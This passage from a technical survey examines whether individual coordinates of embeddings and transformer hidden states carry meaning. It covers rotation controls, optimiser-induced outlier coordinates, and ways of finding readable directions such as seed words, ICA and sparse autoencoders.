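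In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) dropped coordinates and also stored the remaining ones with fewer bits. Qwen3-Embedding-8B kept 99% of its classification score (88.6, down from 89.5) with about a thousandth of the original storage. In retrieval, gte-Qwen2 kept 52% of its score within that storage limit and 96% with ten times as much storage.

Language models tolerate deletion less well. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final hidden state, and the matching half of the output table, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama's score fell from 68% to about 58% and Qwen's from 72% to 71%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both fell from about 76% to below 5%. In a multiple-choice question, the right option only has to outscore three others, while a mathematics answer is a long chain of tokens in which one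 wrong token can spoil the rest. On a third test, SQuAD 2.0, both models scored 50.07% whichever half was removed, which is the score a model gets for declining to answer every question. The small drop from their original scores on that test is therefore misleading.

### What redundancy does and doesn't imply

None of these results shows that the coordinates are meaningless. If a weather station records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, deleting either number loses no information, yet each has a clear meaning. Small drops in performance after deletion show that the task doesn't depend on any one coordinate. Even a large drop wouldn't establish that a coordinate has a single meaning, since it might carry an essential part of many different properties.

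Small losses are, however, what one would expect if the axes were arbitrary. Keeping 384 random coordinates out of 768 then amounts to estimating each cosine from a random sample of directions. For two texts whose true cosine is *c*, the typical error is about

(1 − *c*²) × √(1/384 − 1/768)

which is 0.036 for unrelated texts (*c* = 0) and 0.013 for texts with a cosine of 0.8. Errors of that size leave broad groupings alone but can swap two passages with nearly equal scores, which fits the finding that retrieval suffers more than classification. If, on the other hand, each property lived on its own coordinate, deleting half of them at random would wipe out half of the properties and leave the rest untouched. An average over many tasks can't easily tell these cases apart, so a deletion study that aims to find meanings should report the damage property by property.

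Training can also make the order of the coordinates matter. Matryoshka training applies the loss to the first 64 numbers of each embedding, the first 128 and so on, as well as to the whole, so that users can cut embeddings short. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) tested three encoders trained this way by checking how often an item's nearest neighbours belong to its own narrow category. The first coordinates did better than the same number of coordinates taken from the end or after shuffling. With this training, a rotation that mixed the first 64 coordinates with the others would change the loss, but a rotation within the first 64 would not, so the loss still doesn't single out coordinate 12. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary embeddings also withstand truncation, except when it is heavy.

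### Repeating the test on rotated axes

To make a random rotation for embeddings of 768 numbers, you can fill a 768 × 768 matrix with draws from a normal distribution, take the orthogonal matrix from its QR decomposition (a standard routine in numerical software), and multiply every embedding by it. You can then rerun the whole test on the rotated embeddings, with the same items, categories and search for the best coordinate, and repeat this for perhaps twenty rotations.

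Suppose the original GloVe coordinates score 12.0% and the rotated ones average 6%. GloVe's own axes would then be more readable than arbitrary ones, and something in the training must have favoured them. If the rotated coordinates also score about 12%, the score comes from the clustering of related words, and GloVe's axes are no more readable than arbitrary ones. Şenel and colleagues compared GloVe with random vectors, not with rotated copies of itself, so we can't tell from their figures which is the case. They cite Zobnin's proof that, on a measure based on clustering along the axes, a rotation redistributes an embedding's interpretability among the coordinates without changing the total. They also trained GloVe again from different starting values and got similar numbers of peaks for each category, but two arbitrary rotations of one space could easily be that similar.

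In this control, averaging over hundreds of coordinates can hide one that is special, so it makes sense to compare the best scores as well as the averages. Even when the rotated axes do equally well, an original coordinate may still be interpretable. For example, coordinate 2 of that GloVe run picks out the sciences, whether or not some arbitrary direction would do so just as well.

### Comparing separately trained models

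If training gave each coordinate a fixed role, two training runs might produce the same roles, perhaps in a different order. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for such a match in nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model whose hidden states have 512 coordinates. The copies have the same architecture but started from different random weights.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on the hidden states of one copy. When applied to the other copies, it did worse from the third layer on than predicting the average vector. McCann then ran pairs of copies on the same texts, collected their hidden states in two matrices A₁ and A₂, and found the rotation R that makes A₂R as close as possible to A₁. This is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Once the other copies' hidden states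 were multiplied by R, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variance.

The rotations look random. By a standard measure, their distance from the identity matrix, which leaves every axis in place, averages 31.99, compared with 32.00 for random rotations of 512 axes. The rotation angles of R also match those of random rotations. The best reordering of the axes is only 7% closer to R than the original order is, as it would be for a random matrix. Coordinate 275 in one copy therefore corresponds to a mixture of nearly all the coordinates in another.

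The recovery of 85% to 99% is limited evidence, because a high figure can come from matching the overall shape of the cloud of vectors without matching its details. On a much smaller model, McCann fed the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and correlations as real hidden states, and it still explained 94% to 98% of the variance. A stricter check is whether each of the autoencoder's directions becomes active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. This suggests that a rotation explains a good part of the difference between the copies, but far from all of it.

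Axes can also drift within a single training run. The best rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one copy's training was a distance of 16.8 from no rotation, about half the 32.0 found between separate copies. A coordinate may therefore track something different at a later checkpoint.

### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the hidden state take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, no coordinate should look different from the others. These outlier coordinates are the main sign that transformers have a privileged basis, meaning axes that differ systematically from arbitrary directions.

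Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and hidden states of 1,280 numbers. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value went above 6 anywhere in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

Because any such threshold is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. For one hidden state, it is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the axes are arbitrary, every feature of the text spreads over all the coordinates, so each coordinate is a sum of many small contributions. Such sums are close to normally distributed, so their kurtosis should be close to 3.

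A single outlier can greatly increase the kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the last one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the axes, adding roughly 0.56 to each, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. Elhage and colleagues found that their model's kurtosis was far above 3 on the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A value well above 3 reveals a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the values on privileged axes could happen to be normally distributed.

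They then took the suspects one by one.

1. **Normalisation.** LayerNorm depends on the axes through its mean subtraction and its separate gains. They trained a model with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates, which removes this dependence. The model performed as well as before, and its tails were as heavy or heavier.
2. **Rounding in the finished model.** Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large values on separate coordinates. They rotated the finished model and compensated in its weights. The loss, about 3.02, rose by a tiny amount, far less than it varies between training runs.
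3. **Rounding during training.** They trained a model in which a fixed random rotation sits between the hidden state and the layers, so that the layers compute on one set of axes and pass information along another. It learned as well as the original. The kurtosis of the hidden state was almost exactly 3, but on the axes where the layers compute, the heavy tails were back.
4. **A different rotation for every layer.** This model also learned as well. The hidden state again had a kurtosis of 3, and even on the layers' own axes only small tails remained, mostly in the early layers. Large outliers appear only when all the layers share the same axes.

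The third experiment ties the outliers to the axes in which the layers' weights are stored. The optimiser, Adam, also works on those axes, because it adjusts the step for each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore attributed the outliers to Adam, but only tentatively, because they had ruled out other explanations without training a model that didn't use Adam.

### Training with and without Adam

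*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison on GPT-2-style language models with 130 million parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it has no preferred axes. RMSProp rescales each weight's step much as Adam does. OrthoAdam, the paper's own variant of Adam, applies a random rotation to the gradient, then Adam's rescaling, and then rotates the result back. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

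| Optimiser | Gains in normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for all coordinates | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One for all coordinates | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | One for all coordinates | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | One for all coordinates | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | 3.0 | 26.8 |
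| OrthoAdam | One for each coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The row for SGD without momentum is weak evidence by itself, because that model also predicts worse. OrthoAdam is a cleaner comparison, since its model trained for as long as the Adam model and reached nearly the same perplexity, but has no outliers. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, switching to OrthoAdam and changing the attention reduced the kurtosis for tokens after the first from 352 to 3 with no loss of performance. Outliers are therefore a side effect of training that a good model doesn't need.

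The last row shows that outliers return even under OrthoAdam when each coordinate has its own gain. Elhage and colleagues had found that removing those separate gains doesn't eliminate the outliers if the model is still trained with Adam. Together, the two studies suggest that either Adam or the use of separate gains can produce outliers on its own. Kaul and colleagues also had to change the softmax in attention, because otherwise the first token of each text kept extreme values for a separate reason.

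### Which changes of axes Adam can detect

The map with the town hall shows how an optimiser can depend on the axes. Suppose the direction of steepest descent for a pair of weights is the direction of the mill, (3, 4). SGD takes a step proportional to (3, 4). Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. At the first step this leaves only the signs, so Adam moves north-east, by (1, 1) times the learning rate. On the redrawn map, whose first axis points to the mill, the direction of steepest descent is (5, 0), and Adam moves directly towards the mill, by (1, 0) times the learning rate. SGD moves towards the mill on both maps, so only Adam's direction depends on the choice of axes.

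Adam takes an equivalent step when axes are swapped or reversed. Swapping them turns the gradient (3, 4) into (4, 3) and leaves the step at (1, 1), while reversing an axis reverses the step along it. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains the general rule. Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring commutes with reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs but not with other rotations. Of the nine optimisers in the paper, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and a sign-based method also depend on the axes in this way, while plain gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one step size for all weights do not.

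Singh also tested the rule inside transformers, starting with two models that had identical outputs and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under gradient descent the models remained equivalent, apart from differences as small as those caused by a disturbance of one part in ten million. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. This shows that Adam responds to the axes. It doesn't by itself explain why the response takes the form of a few enormous coordinates, and Kaul and colleagues don't derive that either.

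A few coordinates could be privileged while the great majority are close to arbitrary, even though McCann found that separate copies of a model differ by a random rotation. McCann's statistic is computed over the whole matrix, so a handful of special coordinates would barely change it. If ten of the 512 axes matched perfectly between two copies and the rest were random, the distance that McCann measured would fall only from 32.0 to 31.7.

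### Privileged is not the same as interpretable

A coordinate is privileged if the training or the architecture treats it differently from the others, and interpretable if a person can translate its value into a property of the input. Outlier coordinates are privileged but may not be interpretable. Kaul and colleagues observe that the same ones are large for every input, and suspect that they correspond to no feature of the text. A coordinate of a randomly rotated embedding is not privileged, but it could happen to line up with a topic and so be interpretable.

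Whether a coordinate matters to the model is a third question. According to Takeshita and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues showed in 2021 that removing a few outlier coordinates from inside a language model can badly damage it. Removing outliers from finished text embeddings did not cause similar damage. In five of the six encoders, it had about the same effect as removing the same number of ordinary coordinates, and in E5-Mistral, removing 32 outliers raised the retrieval score from about 0.63 to 0.65. Coordinates with large values can also dominate cosine similarity, whatever they mean.

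### What a claim about one coordinate needs

*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (Karwa and Singh, 2025) links individual embedding coordinates to linguistic properties such as negation. For each property, Karwa and Singh generated 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in that property, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". They averaged the final hidden states of BERT, an older language model with 768 coordinates, to get one vector per sentence. Then they scored each coordinate by a weighted sum of three statistics. These measure how consistently the coordinate's value shifts within a pair, how much information the value gives about which sentence is which, and how much weight a classifier gives the coordinate. Coordinate 544 ranked highest for negation, with a score of 0.9987 out of 1, and coordinate 180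 ranked highest for definiteness ("the bird" against "a bird"), with a score of 1.0.

Those scores are relative. Each statistic is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before the sum, so a coordinate scores 1 by beating the other 767, even if it doesn't predict the property perfectly. Pairs of synonyms have no consistent order and showed no significant shift on any coordinate, yet their top score was still 0.88. For definiteness, a classifier needed the best 25 coordinates to come within 5% of its accuracy with all 768. It still got 84% of the definiteness pairs right when it used the best 25 coordinates for a different property, intensifiers such as "surprisingly".

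One coordinate would stand out even if the axes were arbitrary. Suppose negation shifts the embedding in a fixed direction unrelated to the axes. That direction has a typical cosine of 0.036 with each of the 768 axes, but its cosine with the best-aligned axis is about 0.12. With 1,000 pairs, even this slight alignment can produce a highly statistically significant shift along that axis.

To support the claim that "coordinate 275 means X", a study would need to supply the following:

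- **The exact source of the vectors.** The claim holds for one set of weights, one layer and one way of combining tokens into a vector.
- **New examples that separate X from its companions.** Adding "not" makes a sentence negative, but it also makes it longer and adds one particular word. If the coordinate tracks negation, it should respond in the same way to "never", "without" and "failed to", and stay put when a harmless word is added.
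- **The whole range of values.** High values should go with X, low values with its absence or opposite, and middling values with something in between. Twenty examples from the top can't show this.
- **Selectivity.** Other properties should leave the coordinate mostly unchanged. If it also responds to tense, topic and sentence length, "X" is at best a part of what it means.
- **A comparison with rotated axes.** The coordinate should beat the best of 768 rotated coordinates, found by the same search, since the original was also the best of 768.
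- **An intervention.** Changing the coordinate alone should change the model's behaviour with respect to X and little else. Karwa and Singh leave this step to future work. Redundancy makes a failure here hard to interpret, because other coordinates may hold the same information, but a success is strong evidence that the model uses the coordinate in that way.
- **Other training runs, if the claim is about more than one model.** The number 275 itself needn't carry over, since Adam is indifferent to the order of the axes. But some single coordinate in the second model should pass the same tests, and McCann's rotations suggest that for most coordinates none will.

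## Finding directions that can be read when coordinates cannot

A direction in an embedding space can track a property of texts cleanly even if no single coordinate does. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding moves along one direction as formality changes and along a perpendicular direction as length changes, with both directions at 45° to the coordinate axes. Each coordinate then responds to both properties. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this mixing loses no information, because rotating the axes by 45° gives each property its own coordinate again. The difficulty is finding the right directions when they aren't known in advance.

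### More features than coordinates

Rotating the axes can separate at most as many properties, or features, as there are coordinates. A network may need to represent many more, and it can do this through superposition, storing features along directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer coordinates and then reconstruct it. When the features were active most of the time, networks with two coordinates stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. They stored more than two when each feature was rarely active.

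Three features fit into two coordinates if their directions are 120° apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the vector is (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero gives the original feature strengths, 0, 2 and 0. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active.

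An embedding with more coordinates can hold far more features, as long as few are active at once. Suppose an embedding of 768 numbers represents 16,384 features with random directions, and 50 of the features are active with strength 1. Two such directions have a typical cosine of 0.036, so reading off one feature picks up a typical error of √50 × 0.036, or about 0.25, from the others. With 5,000 active features, the error would be about 2.5, which is larger than the feature's own strength of 1. Arranging the directions carefully would barely reduce the typical cosine, because a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that the root mean square cosine between *N* directions in *d* coordinates is at least √((*N* − *d*)/(*d*(*N* − 1))), which is 0.035 here.

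### A direction from seed words

For a property named in advance, a few words with opposite meanings can be enough. *Semantic projection* (2018) ranked animals by size along the line from "small" to "big", and by danger along the line from "safe" to "dangerous". Erk and Apidianaki (2024) describe the usual version of the method in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*:

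1. Choose several pairs of opposites. For danger, one set of seeds is "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" against "safe", "harmless" and "calm".
2. Subtract one vector of each pair from the other and average the differences, which gives a vector **d**.
3. Compute the position of any other word, with vector **a**, as **a**·**d**/‖**d**‖.
4. Compare these positions with people's ratings of the same words, for instance by counting how many pairs of words both put in the same order.

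In a made-up space of two coordinates, let "large" minus "small" be (2, 1) and "huge" minus "tiny" be (4, 7). Their average, (3, 4), has length 5. Projected onto this direction, a mouse at (1, 0.5) has position 1, a dog at (3, 0.5) has 2.2 and an elephant at (2, 3) has 3.6. Neither coordinate alone gives this order, because the first is higher for the dog than for the elephant and the second is the same for the dog and the mouse.

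*Semantic projection* reports that such lines predict human judgments across a wide range of everyday objects and properties, but the result depends on the seeds. *Context Matters* (2019) uses objects from the low and high ends of the scale as seeds and chooses them separately for nature and transport, since bears and vehicles may not vary in size along quite the same line. Seeds can also bring in a second property by accident. Erk and Apidianaki's pairs for formality include "winner" and "recipient", and formal words tend to be rarer, so the direction might partly measure frequency. They therefore compare it with a ranking by frequency alone.

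If ratings are available, they can also help to choose the direction. Erk and Apidianaki look for the vector **f** that minimises

Σ (**w**·**f** − *c y* − *b*)²

where **w** is a word's vector, *y* is its average human rating, and *c* and *b* convert between the two scales. They combine this with the seed words and find markedly better predictions, especially where the seeds alone did badly. The seed direction for size, for example, had made bees and ants too big. Such a fit needs testing on words left out of it. Most of the rated categories have about 50 words, and with 300 coordinates a fit to 50 words can usually reproduce any ratings exactly, even random ones.

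### Independent component analysis

Seed words can only find properties that somebody has thought of. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a full set of readable axes without any labels. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) apply it in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, in these steps:

1. Subtract the mean from all the embeddings.
2. Whiten them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated directions in order of variance, and dividing the values along each by their standard deviation makes the variance 1 in every direction.
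3. Rotate the whitened vectors until the values on each axis are as far from a normal distribution as possible. A standard algorithm, FastICA, carries out the search.
4. Reverse any axis whose longer tail is on the negative side, scale each vector to length one, and read the words with the highest values on each axis.

The third step works because a sum of independent quantities is closer to a normal distribution than its parts. Suppose the features "about cars" and "Italian" each apply independently to 1% of words, with value 1 where they apply and 0 elsewhere. On an axis of its own, each feature has a kurtosis of 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. On an axis halfway between them, the kurtosis is only about 51, so the search selects the axes with one feature each.

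PCA has no such preference because it uses only variances and correlations. In this example, the two features have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The same is true of any other pair of axes at right angles in their plane, so PCA may return directions that mix cars and Italy. Even when variances differ, the direction of greatest variance often combines several features.

In Yamagiwa and colleagues' word2vec vectors, "ferrari" has high values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things, and "kurosawa" has high values on axes for film and Japanese things. Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran an automated word intrusion test, in which a higher score means the intruder is further from the axis's top words. ICA scored 1.57, PCA scored 1.13, and whitened vectors on axes close to the original coordinates scored 1.04. The three sets of vectors differ only by a rotation, so ICA's higher score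 must come from its choice of axes.

ICA finds similar axes in different languages and models. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran it separately on word vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They matched the axes using translated words and found shared ones for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. Many axes also matched between English word vectors, BERT and five image models.

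The match is far from complete. Across five European languages, the ICA axes gave the right translation for 19% of English words, compared with 1% for PCA and 85% for a rotation fitted to known translations. When the researchers first stretched and rotated each language's vectors with a random matrix, the fitted rotation dropped to 19%. ICA stayed at 19% because whitening undoes the effect of any invertible matrix, up to a rotation. The ICA axes therefore don't depend on the stretches that word2vec's loss leaves arbitrary.

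ICA can't find more axes than there are coordinates, so it can't fully separate features in superposition. It also fails if the embeddings follow a normal distribution, since every rotation then looks the same.

### Splitting a cosine into readable parts

The cosine of two vectors of length one is the sum, over all axes, of the products of their coordinates. For the mill and the church on the map, scaled to length one, the sum is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The first of the redrawn axes points to the mill, so on those axes the sum is 0.96 + 0. The total is the same, but all of it now comes from the first axis.

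Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, use this to explain why two words are similar. After ICA and scaling to length one, the GloVe vectors of "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485:

| Axis | "ultraviolet" | "light" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.296 |
| Chemistry | 0.265 | 0.114 | 0.030 |
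| Function words | 0.06 | 0.379 | 0.022 |
| Boxing | 0.06 | 0.230 | 0.014 |
| The other 296 axes | | | 0.123 |
| Total | | | 0.485 |

About 61% of the similarity between "light" and "ultraviolet" comes from the spectrum axis. "Light" also has a high value for boxing, probably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight, but "ultraviolet" hardly shares it. The principal components give the same total, 0.485, but as the sum of many small products with no obvious meaning.

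Some products will be positive by chance. If the values on each axis were random, a product would have a standard deviation of 1/300, or 0.0033. After correcting for testing 300 axes, Yamagiwa and colleagues count spectrum and chemistry as significant, while function words just miss the threshold.

The breakdown applies to the whitened vectors, so 0.485 may differ from the cosine of the original GloVe vectors. Rotating from PCA to ICA axes doesn't change cosines, but subtracting the mean and whitening do. The axes are at right angles after whitening but generally not in the original space, so splitting the original cosine along them would add products between different axes to the sum.

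### Sparse autoencoders

To separate features in superposition, a method has to allow more directions than coordinates. The sparse autoencoder, which McCann used to compare copies of a model, can do this because its list of learned directions, called a dictionary, can be much longer than the embedding. Its first half, also called an encoder but unrelated to the text encoders discussed so far, turns an embedding **x** into a long list **z** of feature strengths. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the embedding from them:

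- **z** = TopK(W₁(**x** − **b**) + **c**)
- **x̂** = W₂**z** + **b**

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. Each column of W₂ is one direction of the dictionary, and **b** and **c** are learned offsets. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖². Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the strengths. In the example with three directions in two coordinates, *k* = 1 is enough to encode (−1, 1.73) as the strengths (0, 2, 0) and reconstruct it without error.

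The user chooses the dictionary size and *k*. Afterwards, a language model usually writes a short description of a feature based on the texts where the feature is strongest, often along with some where it is inactive.

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from SimLM, a text encoder for search. The autoencoders had 32 times as many features as the embeddings had coordinates. The table shows the results as more features were allowed to be active. The error is relative to that of always predicting the average embedding. The retrieval score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right passage, and the original embeddings score 0.411. For the last column, a language model had to pick, from ten passages, the one that didn't activate a feature.

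| Active features per text | Reconstruction error | Retrieval score | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

Using more active features preserves more of the embedding but makes each feature harder to interpret. Even with 128 active features, the reconstructed embeddings score about a tenth lower on retrieval than the originals, so the explanation is missing some of the information useful for retrieval.

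Park and colleagues also tested the descriptions on people. Given the descriptions and strengths for one passage, annotators picked it out of ten with 94% accuracy. The other nine were random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. In a second task, annotators saw two passages and the descriptions, and predicted which passage the encoder would rank higher for a query. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, but they might often have guessed correctly from the passages alone.

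Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, report weaker results for an average feature. They trained an autoencoder on embeddings of medical texts, with 1,024 numbers per embedding and a dictionary of 3,072 features, 64 of them active at a time. Given a feature's description, a language model predicted whether the feature would be active on new texts. The correlation between its predictions and the feature's actual activity was 0.44 on the training collection, and 0.23 to 0.33 on five collections that weren't used to train the autoencoder. The correlations were lower for the original coordinates on every collection. Five medical experts, with their answers averaged, got 27 out of 30 cases right, but Bouchacourt and Brison had drawn those features from the 60 with the best automated scores.

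Training on reconstruction alone cut the retrieval score on the medical collection from 53.1 to 47.8. Adding a contrastive loss, which used the collection's own relevance labels, raised it to 57.1. The version with the contrastive loss scored 4 to 9 points below the original embeddings on the five other collections. The gain therefore comes from extra training on one collection, and the sparse features still lose information on the others.

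Sparse features allow the same breakdown of a cosine as ICA axes. One query in Bouchacourt and Brison's data asks what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, although the right answer was in a passage that ranked 23rd. These are the products for the four features that separate the two passages most:

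| Feature | Acne passage | Right passage |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.056 | 0 |
| Retinoids | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| Surveillance | 0.050 | 0 |
| Infant health | 0 | 0.044 |
| Sum | 0.256 | 0.143 |

The acne passage ranks first because it repeats the words of the query, and its score drops by only 0.044 for not mentioning infants. These figures explain the ranking computed from the sparse features. The original embeddings contain information that the reconstruction lost, so they may rank the passages differently.

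Part of the loss may come from working on a single vector per text. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead decompose a search model's hidden states at every token into features. They add up each feature's strengths over the text and treat the features like words in an ordinary keyword search. For both single-vector encoders they tested, this matched or beat the encoder's own cosine ranking.

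Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, also start from Llama 3.3 70B's token-level hidden states. They keep each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, which gives an embedding of 65,536 numbers, most of which have a written description. They compared how often features occur in different models' answers and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. A language model that checked the answers confirmed a difference of 20 percentage points.

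### Checking that a direction is real

A readable description and a low reconstruction error can both mislead. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who built artificial 100-dimensional embeddings from 3,200 known directions. Sparse autoencoders with 3,200 features explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions matched a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In another test, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common quality measures.

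Any score for a direction therefore needs a baseline with random directions. For seed words, you can build directions from random pairs of words and see how well they predict the same ratings. For ICA, you can rotate the whitened vectors at random. For a sparse autoencoder, the baseline is one with untrained or frozen directions, described and scored in the same way. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) included an untrained autoencoder, whose descriptions predicted activity less well than those of the trained ones.

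The new examples must not include any texts used to write the description. Bouchacourt and Brison excluded those texts from scoring, along with every other passage from the same articles. For seed words, we can test whether the seeds agree with each other by leaving out one at a time and checking that it falls on the correct side.

The next check is to repeat the analysis with different random starting values. Clavié and colleagues trained each autoencoder five times and averaged the retrieval scores, but runs with similar scores may have learned different features. To check, you can pair up the dictionary directions from two runs and compute the cosine of each pair. Among 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so chance would not explain a pair at 0.8.

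An intervention tests whether anything depends on the direction. With a direction **u** of length one, replacing **x** by **x** − (**x**·**u**)**u** removes it from an embedding. When Yamagiwa and colleagues set the "female" axis of "woman" to zero, the vector moved closer to "man" and "boy". Cai and colleagues took the features that a query and a document shared and removed them from the document's original embedding. The similarity fell on all seven of their datasets, and the drop was larger on average than when they removed the same number of features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This comparison is more informative than the drop alone, which is nearly guaranteed when both vectors point the same way along the removed directions. The experiment is evidence that the directions influence the score, but not that their descriptions are accurate.

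If the property has a name and labelled examples, a direction fitted to the labels may recover it better than a dictionary does. Shi and colleagues cite a study of a network trained on chess games, in which fitted directions scored 0.98 at recovering the state of the board and the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.85.

### Features that need more than one direction

All three procedures assume that a feature is a single direction, and that an embedding further along it has more of the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects exceptions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and several language models represent the numbers they use in addition on a spiral. The survey concludes that some features, but not all, are directions.

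Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Their first coordinates are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday, −0.22 for Wednesday, −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, −0.22 for Saturday and 0.62 for Sunday, so Tuesday and Sunday have the same position on this axis. Other axes may separate all seven days, but none places Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. Seed words can't provide a direction for the order of the days either, because the steps from each day to the next all point in different directions and average to exactly zero.

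A sparse autoencoder could give each day of the week its own direction. Each feature would then have a clear description, but you couldn't tell from the list of features that the days form a circle. To see the circle, you can average the embeddings for each day over many texts, plot the seven averages on their first two principal components, and check that texts left out of the averages fall near the average for their day.

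When no single direction seems to represent a feature, describing the feature differently may reveal one. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on a network trained on games of Othello. Fitted directions identified black and white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy, as if the network stored the board in a more complicated way. Directions fitted to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's were 99% accurate.

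## Checking whether cosine similarity suits a given set of embeddings

Cosine similarity is a sum of one product per coordinate, and the coordinates may contribute unequally. In the hidden states of some language models, one coordinate out of 768 supplies almost the whole sum. Embeddings that are spread unevenly are called anisotropic. They may all share a large offset from the origin, or most of their variance may lie along a few directions, and these two problems need different fixes.

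### What to measure

Start with a few thousand texts of the kind you want to compare, embed them, and take five measurements:

1. Draw random pairs and average their cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 pairs for each layer of a model. Embeddings spread evenly around the origin average close to 0.
2. Compute the variance of each coordinate over all the texts and divide the largest by the total. If 768 coordinates varied equally, each would hold 0.13% of the variance. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, calls an encoder crowded if one coordinate holds more than 1%.
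3. Run principal component analysis and note the shares of the first direction and the first ten. This catches a dominant direction that mixes many coordinates.
4. Find each coordinate's contribution to the average cosine. For vectors **u** and **v**, coordinate *i* contributes *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ/(‖**u**‖‖**v**‖).
5. Delete the one to five coordinates that contribute most, recompute the cosines of the same pairs, and correlate the new values with the old. A high correlation means that the rest of the embedding still decides which pairs count as similar.

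Suppose two texts have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their dot product is 99 and both have length √101, so their cosine is 0.98. The first coordinate contributes 0.99 and the second −0.01, so the cosine is high only because the embeddings share a large offset in the first coordinate. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

The variance measurement would not detect this offset, because the first coordinate never changes. Suppose instead that the texts are divided evenly among (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Random pairs have cosines of 1, 0.98, −0.98 and −1, which average 0, so the first measurement doesn't reveal a problem. But the first coordinate holds 99% of the variance and determines whether each cosine is near 1 or near −1. If the second coordinate represents the meaning, (10, 1) should be closer to (−10, 1) than to (10,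 −1), but its cosine is −0.98 with the former and 0.98 with the latter.

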